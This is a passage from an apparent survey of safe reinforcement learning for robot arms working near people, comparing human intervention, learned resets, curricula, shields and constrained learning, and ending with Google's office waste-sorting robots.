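The supervisor's working time falls much less than the intervention rate. In the PACT experiments, the average training run fell from 81 to 63 minutes. Multiplying each task's duration by its intervention rate suggests that the time spent steering fell from about 40 minutes to 24, but someone still had to watch for the full 63 minutes.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the human operator from training. Their system, AutoSERL, records one demonstration and guides the arm back if it strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. On six tasks, including inserting plugs and opening a drawer, the final policies succeeded in all 50 test attempts. On five of the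 six, training took no longer than with HIL-SERL.

AutoSERL avoids obstacles because the person who recorded the demonstration steered around them. This works for a fixed obstacle such as a shelf, but a person may now be standing where the path was clear during the recording, and the guidance would move the arm towards them. The guidance can also be wrong about the task. Lin and colleagues found that an arm guided by AutoSERL closed its gripper without grasping the ring, then moved to the ring's destination as if it were holding it. In their tests, AutoSERL still needed a person for 14% of steps.

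### When the supervisor should step in

These intervention rates depend heavily on the laboratory. Lin and colleagues used the same model of arm as Deng and colleagues, and three of their tasks have the same names. Yet HIL-SERL's intervention rate for wiping a whiteboard was 30.5% in the earlier paper and 63.1% in the later one, and for folding a towel it was 49.8% and 76.6%. The definition of the measure doesn't explain differences this large, so the operators, the details of the tasks or the rules for stepping in must have differed.

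Rules for when an operator should step in can be nearly opposite. Iavorskaia and colleagues tell the operator to take over when a movement is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot cannot undo. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises the operator to control the first three to five episodes completely. If the arm later heads in a badly wrong direction, the operator should leave it alone until the episode times out, and should step in early only after the same mistake has happened twice in the same place.

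Zhao and colleagues have a good reason not to help the robot with every small mistake. It would come to rely on the help, and it learns more by seeing where its own actions lead. Limits on the gripper's position kept the arm within a small area, although the gripper could rotate freely. The procedure is sensible when nobody is at the table. If someone is sitting there, a second bad swing could hit them, so the supervisor would need a separate rule to take over at once whenever anyone is within reach.

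The same paper also questions whether human corrections are always worth copying. Its method, SiLRI, measures how consistent people's actions are in each situation and requires

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s)

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s, β(s) is the average human action, σ(s) is how much human actions vary and κ is a constant. Where people agree, the policy has to stay close to what they do. Where they fumble, it can look for something better. SiLRI reached 90% success in no more than half the time HIL-SERL needed, and it learned to hang a decorative knot on a hook in 100% of attempts.

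Operators also differ in skill. A skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, and an unskilled one needed 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% with either operator, while the success rate of a method that only imitates people was much less stable.

*ReF-HIL* separates short corrections from takeovers that last until the task is finished, and lets the operator mark states from which the robot cannot recover. This is closer to what a safety record needs, because it distinguishes minor corrections from unrecoverable states. Its policies reached 90% success on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of training. On the same tasks, HIL-SERL ended between 0% and 17%, far below its results in the other laboratories. Those laboratories used different tasks, but the gap is another reason not to compare figures across papers.

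### The harm that intervention rates miss

The main results in these papers are success rates, intervention rates and training times. They do not include how often the arm touched something it should have avoided, how close it came to a person, or how often the operator reacted too late. A takeover half a second before a collision raises the intervention rate as much as a takeover half a second after it.

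A falling intervention rate is not proof that a robot is becoming safer. Suppose an arm makes ten dangerous swings an hour and the operator stops all ten. A week later it still makes ten, but the operator is bored and stops only six. The intervention rate has fallen by 40%, but the operator now misses four dangerous swings an hour.

Better records would be fairly easy to keep. For each takeover, the operator could note whether the arm was stuck, about to damage something, or about to hit someone. The software could save the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person at that moment. A force sensor could record every contact, including those the operator missed.

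The newest methods require supervisors to stay ready for long periods with little to do. In the UniIntervene++ experiments, learning to move a ring from one place to another took 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. Lin and colleagues report that takeovers happened mainly early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states, so the supervisor had almost nothing to do for most of the session.

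Psychologists have long known that people watching for rare events miss more of them as time goes on. The paper that introduced AutoSERL gives fatigue and inconsistent response times as reasons to replace human operators, but it does not measure either. The other papers on takeovers discussed here do not measure them either. We therefore largely have to guess how well a supervisor protects bystanders in the second hour of robot training.

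Even an alert supervisor is slow compared with a shield. Thumm and Althoff's shield checks the arm every 4 milliseconds. Suppose a supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to notice a bad swing, decide to act and push the controller. If the robot accepts seven commands a second, as in Res-HIL, the push may not take effect for another 0.14 seconds. In those 0.84 seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 21 cm and one moving at 1 m/s travels 84 cm, before either begins to brake.

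Missed dangers also add up. The arm in the earlier example takes a harmful action about 14 times in an eight-hour shift. Even an impressive supervisor who catches 95% of these would still miss about seven harmful actions every ten shifts. A person is better suited to noticing slow or unusual dangers, and a shield or a low speed limit can deal with sudden ones.

### Learning to reset

Resetting takes up much of a supervisor's time, because somebody has to put the cup back after every attempt. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which a robot learns to do the resetting along with its task. A forward policy attempts the task and earns the usual reward, and a reset policy earns reward for returning everything to the starting state. The two take turns, so the robot can practise with far less help.

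The reset policy also acts as a safety check. Before the robot carries out an action, the algorithm estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. Suppose a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. The estimate, Q_reset(s, a), is then the probability of getting back to the start after action a in state s. If

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over immediately. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. With Q_min at 0.4, the robot refuses any action that leaves it less than a 40% chance of getting back.

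A network can be badly wrong about unfamiliar states, so the algorithm trains 20 of them and usually aborts if any one outputs a value below the threshold. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the robot signals for a manual reset.

All the experiments took place in simulation:

- In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer to learn.
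- A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned more slowly than one that received a manual reset after every episode, but eventually performed equally well with half as many manual resets.
- A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and also performed better.

Allowing the pushing arm four attempts to reset before a person intervened cut manual resets by another factor of 2.5, but its reward fell by up to a quarter.

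Early aborts cannot prevent the robot's first encounter with a danger. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has to get into trouble and need a manual reset at least once, in the same situation or a similar one, before it learns to stay away. Saunders and colleagues found that penalties have the same weakness.

An action can also be reversible for the robot and still hurt someone. An arm that strikes a hand and swings back has returned to its starting position, and the cup may be where it was. The reset policy would give this action a high value because its reward measures the state of the robot and the objects, not the hand. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their method, which treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty but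 did not test this.

In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) write that research on automatic resets has generally sidestepped safety. Their robot can backtrack and try again, but it also checks each proposed action with networks that predict collisions, excessive force and other failures. They trained those networks in simulation because the robot would otherwise have had to experience the failures to learn to predict them. This avoids the most dangerous training on real hardware, provided that the simulation includes the dangers the robot will face.

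### Walking in to reset the scene

The person who resets the scene is often the one closest to the robot. If the arm at the shared table makes 200 attempts in a shift and each reset takes ten seconds, someone spends about 33 minutes of the shift with their hands inside the arm's reach. The intervention rate excludes this time because it counts only the steps the robot takes during its attempts.

If the arm stays still during a reset, those 33 minutes are fairly safe. The danger is that someone may think the arm has finished when it hasn't. Under the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, a robot may fail to reset several times before it asks for help. Someone who sees the arm fumble and reaches in could be in its way when it tries again. The policy controlling the arm is still learning, so its movements are hard to predict.

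Learned resets reduce how often anyone has to reach in. If they halved these visits at the table, as they did for the simulated pushing arm, exposure would fall from 33 minutes to about 17. But the remaining visits would be for awkward problems, such as a jammed gripper, a cup on the floor or broken glass, and would be rare enough for people to forget the routine.

The most reliable precaution is to cut power to the motors, independently of the policy, whenever someone opens a gate or steps through a light curtain. The button that restarts the motors can be placed outside the arm's reach. Some laboratories avoid most visits to the robot's workspace by having a second robot do the work a person would go in to do, as Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues did in their air-hockey experiment. When the second robot fails, a person still has to go in, and faces the same risk as a maintenance worker who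 reaches into a machine that seems to have stopped.

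## Does starting with easier or simulated tasks keep early mistakes away from people?

The simplest way to protect people from a robot's early mistakes is to keep people out of its reach while it makes those mistakes. A curriculum that starts with easier or simulated tasks can do this for mistakes such as dropping cups, but a robot can't learn how to behave around people without practising with people or good imitations of them.

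A curriculum can vary the task, the safety budget or the setting. At the shared table, the task might grow from one cup beside the rack to a crowded table. The budget might start low and rise, or start high and fall. The setting might change from a simulation to an empty room and then to a room with people in it. (Google, for example, set up practice rooms for its waste-sorting robots.)

Most curricula vary the task to speed up learning. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a typical curriculum in which a walking robot starts on level ground at modest speeds and later faces rough terrain and pushes. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) raises the commanded speed in steps because policies learn fast movement poorly if it is introduced too early. Neither schedule is meant to protect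 bystanders.

### Easier tasks can be more dangerous

A curriculum based only on difficulty can lead a robot into danger. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a simulated maze with a hazardous area between the start and the final goals. A standard automatic curriculum began with goals near the start and gradually moved them towards the final ones, which put many early goals inside the hazardous area. The finished policy reached every goal safely, but the agent had broken the safety limit many times during training.

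The same could happen at the shared table. If a curriculum moved the rack a few centimetres further away each day, the rack might be next to the cutlery tray, where the person's hands are, for a week.

Koprulu and colleagues propose an alternative with three phases. It first favours tasks with low cost, then tasks with high reward, and finally moves towards the target tasks while checking both cost and reward. In three simulated environments, it had the least excess cost during training among the methods that reliably learned to finish the tasks safely. However, it offers no guarantee, and if the first tasks are unsafe, it may take several rounds to find safer ones. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, also prepare a learner for more dangerous environments, using a curriculum that adapts to its performance.

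### A teacher with a library of rescues

Curriculum induction, which Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, changes how a learner is rescued from danger. One program, the teacher, has a library of reset controllers. Each controller has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the learner, called the student, from there to a safe state. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task. It only has to find out which controller to use at each stage of training, as follows:

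1. The teacher picks a sequence of reset controllers and the conditions for switching between them.
2. A new student trains under the first controller, which rescues it whenever it enters a trigger state.
3. The teacher periodically measures the student's average reward and how often it needs rescuing. Once the reward is high enough and rescues are rare enough, the next controller takes over.
4. When training ends, the teacher scores the final policy without any rescues, and uses the score to choose a better sequence for the next student.

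The student is safe during training if the trigger states surround every dangerous state so completely that no single step can cross them. For safety after training, Turchetta and colleagues give the condition

τ + κ_train ≤ κ

where τ is the average number of rescues allowed per episode, κ_train is the number of failures allowed despite the controller, and κ is the number of failures allowed in use. Rescues count because each one could be an accident once the controller is gone. In one of the experiments, two of the controllers had a τ of 0.1. At the shared table, with 200 attempts in a shift, that would allow 20 potential accidents.

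The first test was Frozen Lake, a simulated grid of 100 squares on which the student must reach a goal without falling into the water. One move in five goes sideways by accident. Two "soft" controllers put the student back where it was one step earlier, and a "hard" one returns it to the start. Without a teacher, students fell in an average of about 3,076 times during training, and the final policies reached the goal in 77% of attempts. With the best curriculum the teacher found, students never fell in during training, and the final policies reached the goal in 96% of attempts. The average final reward rose from 4.3 to 5.4.

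Each controller also prevented every fall when used alone, so their order improved learning but not safety. Students who trained only with the hard reset never learned to reach the goal, while those with only soft resets stopped improving at 83% to 85% because they got used to recovering from mistakes that would be irreversible in actual use. The best curriculum started with a soft reset, then switched to the hard one.

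In the second test, Lunar Lander, students learned to land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground they could not sense. A narrow controller kept them close to the column of space above the pad, and a wide one gave them more room.

| Training | Average failures during training | Failure rate in use | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 236.3 |
| Narrow controller only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 183.0 |
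| Wide controller only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 210.6 |
| Best curriculum (narrow, then wide) | 1.6 | 10.5% | 233.8 |

The curriculum cut training failures by a factor of almost 800 with very little loss of reward. But the students with the fewest failures during training had the most failures when used after training. The narrow controller had kept them out of situations they would later have to handle alone.

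These failure counts leave out the unprotected tests used to find a good curriculum, in which the teacher scored each finished student without any rescues. Turchetta and colleagues describe a way to run these tests under a protective controller, but did not use it in the experiments. The search also takes time. The Frozen Lake teacher needed 30 students, each training for 110,000 steps, which would take about 183 hours in total at the shared table's five actions a second.

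Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding the curriculum in simulation and then using it with physical robots. The Lunar Lander results offer some support, because the curriculum also worked for students with noisy sensors, which averaged about 3 training failures instead of 1,652. A reset controller for an arm near people is harder to build because it can move the arm back but not the person's hand. Its trigger states would have to cover everywhere the hand might go before the arm stops, which is also what a shield calculates.

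### Loosening or tightening the budget

Other methods leave out the rescues and either tighten or loosen the limit on the robot's unsafe behavior as training goes on.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start training with a strict cost budget and then loosen it. In Safety Gym, their method, Simmer, raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They noticed that stricter budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training, and suggest that a policy quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions. In more complex versions, a controller raises the budget when costs are well below it and lowers it when they are well above.

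On six simulated tasks, the cost per step over all of training was 22% to 30% lower than with a fixed budget of 25. The lower budgets account for most of this reduction. If the four stages were equally long, the average budget would be 17.5 per 1,000-step episode, or 1.75 per 100 steps. The measured cost on five of the six tasks was between 1.77 and 1.83 per 100 steps. The final policies were about as safe as those trained with the fixed budget, but on one task they earned noticeably less reward.

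Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start loose and tighten. Their simplest schedule sets the budget to

d = p · d_use + (1 − p) · d_train

where p is the share of training completed, d_train is the loose initial budget and d_use is the final one. They use the example of a robot that has to cross a river to reach its goal and may spend at most five steps in the water. With that limit from the start, two standard algorithms learned to stay where they were. With a gradually tightening limit, both found the way across. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, also tighten constraints gradually, so that the learner can master strict requirements in stages.

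The two directions allow very different amounts of harm before reaching the same final limit. Suppose, as before, that the arm gets one penalty point for each tenth of a second it spends within 10 cm of a hand.

| Schedule over 1,000 episodes | Average budget per episode | Permitted time within 10 cm of a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten steadily from 60 to 25 | 42.5 | 71 minutes |
| Fixed at 25 | 25 | 42 minutes |
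| Loosen from 10 to 25 in four equal stages | 17.5 | 29 minutes |

Only the schedule that starts with a strict safety budget and then loosens it makes sense near people. Shperberg and colleagues intend their alternative for simulators and other places where violations during training do no harm. But loosening has its own risk, because a robot on a very strict budget may learn to do nothing. It also can't prevent the first violations, which Sootla and colleagues call inevitable with their approach.

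### Simulation first, then the real robot

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) describes a method in which a robot learns a set of gentle movements in simulation and transfers only those to the real world, rather than a finished policy.

The simulation is crude and takes less than 20 minutes to build. The robot has no task there. It earns reward for learning movements that each affect one thing, such as the position of its base or its contact with a whiteboard. To this reward the method adds a safety term:

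r_safe = −0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 · (collision) − 0.05 · (excessive force)

Here a is the current action and a_prev is the one before it. The first two parts discourage large or jerky movements. The last two apply only when the robot collides with something or senses too much force. The repertoire no longer changes after 10 million simulated steps.

The real robot then learns its task by choosing from this repertoire. Each movement lasts five seconds, so a 50-minute training run involves only about 600 choices. A robot that started without the repertoire and chose motor commands ten times a second would make 30,000 choices in the same time.

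Hu and colleagues tested SLAC on a two-armed robot with a wheeled base. They compared it with learning from scratch on the real robot and with fine-tuning a policy trained on the task in simulation. Each method had 50 minutes of real-world training per task.

| Task | SLAC: successes in 10 trials | SLAC: unsafe events in training | From scratch: unsafe events | Fine-tuned from simulation: unsafe events |
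|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9 | 1 | 8 | 34 |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8 | 4 | 22 | 37 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9 | 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7 | 0 | 9 | 33 |

SLAC had 5 unsafe events in 200 minutes of training, compared with 45 for learning from scratch and 130 for fine-tuning. It also succeeded in 33 of 40 final trials, while the fine-tuned policies succeeded in 9 and those learned from scratch in none. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the differences are too large to be chance.

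Surprisingly, practising the full task in simulation nearly tripled the number of unsafe events, possibly because an untrained robot seldom reaches the whiteboard, while one trained in an inaccurate simulator goes straight to it and presses too hard. Whether starting in simulation makes learning safer therefore depends on what the robot learns there and whether the training penalizes force and collisions.

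Four of SLAC's five unsafe events happened in the task with an obstacle, a bin that was not in the simulation. The robot had to learn about the bin in the real world, partly by bumping into it. Such a simulation would also leave out people, who move. During a five-second movement, the program that carries it out tracks the robot's body and its position relative to the board, but not people. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 8 m in that time, so SLAC would need a shield or a similar safeguard before anyone could work beside the robot.

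### Letting people come closer

The obvious next step would be to raise a real robot's speed, or let people come closer to it, in stages, and record what goes wrong at each stage. There seems to be almost no published research of this kind.

The closest example protects the robot rather than people. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a small humanoid, 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg, hung from a robot arm by four elastic ropes while it learned to walk on a treadmill. The arm caught the humanoid when it stumbled and lifted it up to start again. The arm gradually reduced its support by moving down 2 cm over 50,000 steps. Twenty minutes of this training doubled the humanoid's walking speed.

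The researchers also tried keeping the support constant. With high support throughout, the humanoid's reward rose quickly, then collapsed when the arm came down for the test, because the policy had learned to rely on the ropes. With low support from the start, the humanoid fell often early on and learned more slowly. Changing the support gradually worked better than keeping it high or low, but the researchers had to design and tune the schedule by hand for this task.

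There is evidence from both simulation and a real robot that a protected stage can teach habits that fail later. The usual remedy is to make the last stage of training as similar as possible to actual use, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises checking that the final training conditions cover those the robot will meet in use. For a robot that will work among people, the last stage therefore has to include people.

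Training in an empty room may even give the arm unsafe habits. Suppose the quickest route to the rack passes over the chair where someone will later sit. While the chair is empty, the arm gets more reward for going that way, and after a few weeks it does so quickly and reliably, a habit that an untrained arm does not have. Engineers could penalize every pass over the chair from the first day, but they cannot mark out in advance where a person will reach for a spoon.

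It is also unclear how to decide when the arm is ready to work near people. In curriculum induction, the teacher moves a student on once the student rarely needs rescuing. But in an empty room, an arm never needs to be stopped from hitting a person, however it moves, so a perfect record there does not show that it is safe around people. Dummies or moving obstacles would make a better test, although they do not react to the arm as people do.

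Raising the speed in stages has a similar problem. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s takes five seconds to cover half a metre, and the person beside it may learn that there is plenty of time to reach across. At 0.25 m/s the same movement takes two seconds and any blow has about six times the energy, but the person's habits also come from the slower stage. It would be safer to treat each increase in speed as a new start, with the shield on and a supervisor watching closely again.

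## How do the four methods compare on the same tasks?

No published study appears to have run all four families of methods on one task. A few compare two of them, almost always in simulation. In those studies, a shield usually prevents more violations during training than constrained learning does. Experiments in which a human supervisor takes over from the robot mostly compare one way of correcting it with another, so it is unknown how a supervisor compares with a shield or constrained learning.

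The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues mostly compares shields with one another, so it helps an engineer choose between shields, but not between a shield and a supervisor or a curriculum.

### Human-Robot Gym

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) has eight simulated tasks in which a robot arm works beside a moving person. Thumm and colleagues trained learners on six of them.

| Task | Safety mode | Result |
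|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | Speed and separation monitoring | Solved |
| Pick and place | Speed and separation monitoring | Solved |
| Lift an object together | Speed and separation monitoring | Partly solved |
| Hand an object to the person | Power and force limiting | Partly solved |
| Take an object from the person | Power and force limiting | Not solved |
| Stack objects together | Speed and separation monitoring | Not solved |
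| Hold an object for inspection | Speed and separation monitoring | Not tested |
| Hammer together | Speed and separation monitoring | Not tested |

An arm that always stops before contact can't hand anything over, so the two handover tasks permit contact. The shield then slows the arm to 5 mm/s before it can touch anyone. This is extremely cautious. At that speed, the 4.3 kg arm from the earlier examples carries about one nine-thousandth of the energy limit for a blunt blow to the hand, and it would need 100 seconds to cross half a metre. (The shield slows the arm only when its calculations show that contact is possible.)

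The benchmark protects every learner with the same shield and reports success rates and rewards, so its results are little help in judging which safety method works best. They do show that a learner can do some jobs well under a strict shield. The best method for pick and place succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts and outperformed the hand-written controller that guided its training.

The simulated person replays motion-capture recordings, between 8 and 15 for each task. When the person has to wait for the robot, the simulator plays the recording forward and backward until the robot has done its part. To check whether learners had just memorized the recordings, Thumm, Trost and Althoff trained them on seven of the nine lifting movements and tested them on the other two. Performance fell only slightly. But all nine movements were recorded in the same kind of staged session, and none included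 a person lunging for a falling cup.

### Shields against constrained learning

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff's study of emergency stops gives the most useful direct evidence because it also combines the two families. They trained each learner in Safety Gym for 2 million steps, with ten runs per task. The shield prevented every safety violation except pressing wrong buttons, which its rule did not cover.

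Adding the damped Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues to the shield made wrong presses much less common. This suggests using a shield to prevent collisions, which engineers can describe in advance, and a learned penalty to discourage undesirable behaviour that is hard to write as a rule. However, the combination earned less reward than the shield with proactive projection, and on the more complicated robot arm the Lagrangian part failed to learn a good policy.

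A shield can also look too short a distance ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, had a simulated vehicle learn to cross a grid of streets where pedestrians block the shortest route at school time. Their method chooses a whole stretch of road at once, up to the next intersection, and estimates the chance of driving all of it safely:

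P(safe) = E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T]

where p_t is the probability that step t is safe and T is the number of steps. If each of ten steps is 95% safe, the whole stretch is only about 60% safe.

The program then multiplies the policy's probability of taking each road by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the policy would take a short road 80% of the time and a detour 20% of the time, and the estimates are 0.1 for the short road and 1 for the detour. The products are 0.08 and 0.2, so the vehicle takes the short road 29% of the time. This shield is softer than the ones described earlier, which would block the short road completely.

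On one map, the vehicle repeated its previous action 30% of the time, like a car that can't brake at once. When the new method learned its safety estimates along the way, it had 80% fewer violations during training than a Lagrangian method and 75% fewer than a shield that checked only one step ahead. These figures imply that the shield had only about 20% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method. When the new method learned its safety estimates beforehand, it had 99% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method.

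On a larger map without this effect, the new method had 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method when the new method learned its estimates during training. The one-step shield also had few violations there, but the vehicle using it never learned to reach its goal.

The 99% figure depends on estimates from earlier driving data, which someone would have to collect. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors have no noise.

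A shield that has to learn how the robot moves can fail early in training, when it is most needed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that constrained methods did not prevent irrecoverable failures on simulated control tasks. Its own shield also allowed violations early on, while its uncertainty estimates were still poor. By the end of training the shield prevented all violations, but the policy was still unsafe without it. *ProSh* (2025), which learns its cost estimates, had better early results, with significantly fewer violations on average.

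### What the final scores hide

Most benchmarks of constrained learning score the finished policy. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, also measured how far four methods went over budget during training. Their measure is

average of max(C − d, 0) / d

over the whole of training, where C is the policy's cost per episode and d is the budget. A policy that spends half of training at twice the budget and the other half within it scores 0.5.

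In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four final policies stayed within budget, but three of the methods had exceeded it during training. P3O was the worst, with an average overshoot during training larger than the budget itself. The one method that never exceeded the budget barely learned the task. P3O also learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, so ranking the methods by learning speed would put the one with the largest overshoot on this task first.

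Tomilin and colleagues also combined constrained learning with a curriculum of three difficulty levels. The curriculum improved final performance on some of the hardest tasks but not on reaching goals among hazards. They did not report whether it reduced violations during training, which would matter most to a person at the shared table.

### The four families side by side

The table combines these comparisons with the main results from the earlier sections.

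| Family | Needed in advance | Promise | Violations in training | Price | Real person present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | A cost and a budget, plus a cautious policy if the limit must hold from the start | Average cost within budget, for the final policy or, with SOOPER, throughout training | Standard methods often go over budget; SOOPER stayed within it on five simulated tasks and a race car | Some reward; tuning | No |
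| Shielding | The robot's braking and the person's position and top speed | The rule holds at every step, if the assumptions are true | No safety-critical collisions in 6,000 simulated episodes, against about 1,200 without the 2022 shield | Slower work and lost options | Yes, with planned movements and with policies trained in simulation, but not during learning |
| Human intervention | A trained operator and usually some demonstrations | None | Seldom reported; with UniIntervene, people controlled 14.6% of steps | Someone has to watch throughout | The supervisor |
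| Curriculum | A safe order of tasks or a set of rescues | Usually none | 1.6 failures per learner, against 1,228.8, in a simulated spacecraft | Extra training, and sometimes unprotected tests | No |

Of the four methods, shielding is the best justified for a robot arm beside a person. It offers the strongest safety guarantee, and engineers can check many of its assumptions before the arm moves. Researchers have also run shielded arms near real people, using planned movements and policies trained in simulation, but none of those policies was still learning during these tests.

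The figures in the violation column, however, can't be compared directly because they measure different events. The shield's zero is for collisions with a moving person, while the curriculum's 1.6 is for failures to land a spacecraft. The event can also vary within a paper. *SHAPO* (2026) counts a violation when a simulated robot enters a hazardous area in one task, presses a wrong button in another, and falls over in two more.

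The number of violations also depends on when the episode ends. In the street grid, a violation ends the episode, so each episode can contain only one. Safety Gym counts every step the robot spends in a hazard, so one slow crossing can add dozens to the total. A robot in the street grid might therefore have a count fifty times lower than one in Safety Gym without being any safer.

Starting policies differ just as much. SOOPER begins with a policy that already stays within the limit, a typical HIL-SERL run begins with 20 demonstrations, and many constrained learners begin with random movements. A fair count of harm would include the demonstrations, earlier data collection and failed curricula, but papers usually report only harm from the main training run.

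The tests also differ in how they represent people. They may use recordings, pedestrians on a grid or no people at all. A method that avoids a recording of someone using a wrench is not necessarily better at avoiding people than one tested only around tyres.

Tuning can change how methods rank on the same task. In one *CRAX* test, reducing the permitted size of each policy update raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader. With three training runs per method, the margin of error on the final scores averaged 40%, so small differences in results between robot-learning papers with only a few runs may be noise.

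### Putting the methods in layers

The four families work at different points, so engineers can use more than one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes this point about constrained learning and runtime checks. Constrained learning limits risk across training, but the resulting policy may still propose unsafe actions, so each action still needs a check as the robot carries it out.

At the shared table, the arm could start with a cautious policy from simulation, much as in Wendl and colleagues' method. Constrained learning would improve that policy, a shield would check every command, and a person would watch with a controller in hand.

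The cautious start removes most of the wild early movements, but the robot can still make mistakes in situations that the simulator did not include, such as a person reaching across during a pause. Constrained learning can make some of these mistakes less common, but it limits them only on average, and the robot has to make some of them first. The shield guards against individual dangerous movements that the average limit still allows.

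The shield does not protect against dangers outside its rules, such as a cracked cup, or against errors in its information about where people are. The supervisor may catch these if they develop slowly, but no layer stops a sudden danger that the rules don't cover. If a cup shatters while the gripper is moving towards someone's wrist, the shield still treats it as a smooth cup, and the supervisor needs most of a second to react. Only a low speed limit, set in advance, would reduce the injury.

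The starting policy has to be cautious as well as competent. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies without a safety limit, then switched to constrained learning. On a task with a simulated two-jointed arm, all but one of the methods still exceeded the limit after the switch.

Layers can also interfere with one another. If the shield prevents every collision and the learner is penalized only for collisions, the measured penalty is zero. The Lagrangian method then does not increase the penalty's weight, and the policy never learns to stay away from people. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff avoided this by giving their constrained learner a one-point penalty each time the shield intervened, so the policy still had a signal to learn from.

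The supervisor poses a similar problem, because a good shield leaves them little to do and their attention may drift when an unusual danger appears. The shield should also check the supervisor's commands, since someone steering the arm away from one hand may not notice another. But it must not stop the supervisor from freeing a hand that the arm has trapped, so the system needs a separate way to release the hand.

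Multiplying the layers' success rates is a mistake because the layers can fail for the same reason. Suppose the cautious policy cuts harmful actions from 14 per shift to 1.4, the shield stops 99% of those, and the supervisor catches half of the rest. If the failures were independent, one harmful action would get through about every 143 shifts. But suppose that in a tenth of the 1.4 cases, an open cupboard door hides the person's hand from both the cameras and the supervisor. Neither the shield nor the supervisor can stop those actions, so one gets through about every seven shifts. Putting a camera behind the door would help more than adding another layer that relies on the existing cameras.

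There appears to be no published test of a cautious starting policy, constrained learning, a shield and a human supervisor together, but researchers have tested parts of this system. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff combined constrained learning with a shield, and Wendl and colleagues combined constrained learning with a cautious starting policy. Human-Robot Gym combines a shield with guidance from a hand-written controller. A test of all four methods could remove one at a time, with padded dummies in place of people, and record which dangers the remaining three missed.

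## What happened when robots learned in places that people use?

Robots have learned in offices, cafés, corridors and factories, but researchers have published very little about whether anyone got hurt. The two best-documented cases are a fleet of Google robots that sorted office waste and a small robot that learned to drive among pedestrians. Neither study reports whether anyone was injured. Neither used constrained learning or a shield backed by a proof, so people's safety depended on simpler precautions.

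The driving robot received a revised policy about once a minute while it moved among people, whereas Google's engineers collected data for a week before training and installing a new policy. Weekly updates leave time to check a policy before a robot uses it near people, but there is almost no time to do this when updates are a minute apart.

### Google's waste-sorting robots

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes two years of work with 23 robots in three office buildings. Each robot was an arm on a wheeled base. The buildings had 30 waste stations with separate trays for recycling, compost and landfill. Office workers with no connection to the project threw away their rubbish as usual, often in the wrong tray. The robots made 3,803 visits to these stations and tried to move each misplaced object to the right tray.

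Most of the practice took place in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots worked continuously at 20 waste stations and staff occasionally reshuffled the rubbish. The classrooms produced 540,000 episodes in four months, while the offices produced 32,500, or about 6% of the total. If office episodes lasted about as long as classroom ones, the offices contributed about 540 of the training set's 9,527 robot hours, or roughly 24 hours per robot.

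The engineers sent robots to the offices only after the policy performed well enough in the classrooms. Training started with a hand-written program that grasped an object about 20% of the time. The engineers ran it in simulation and in the classrooms to give the learning algorithm some early successes. They then used a curriculum of 15 tasks, from picking up any object to sorting a misplaced one, in which attempts at easy tasks occasionally led to success at harder ones.

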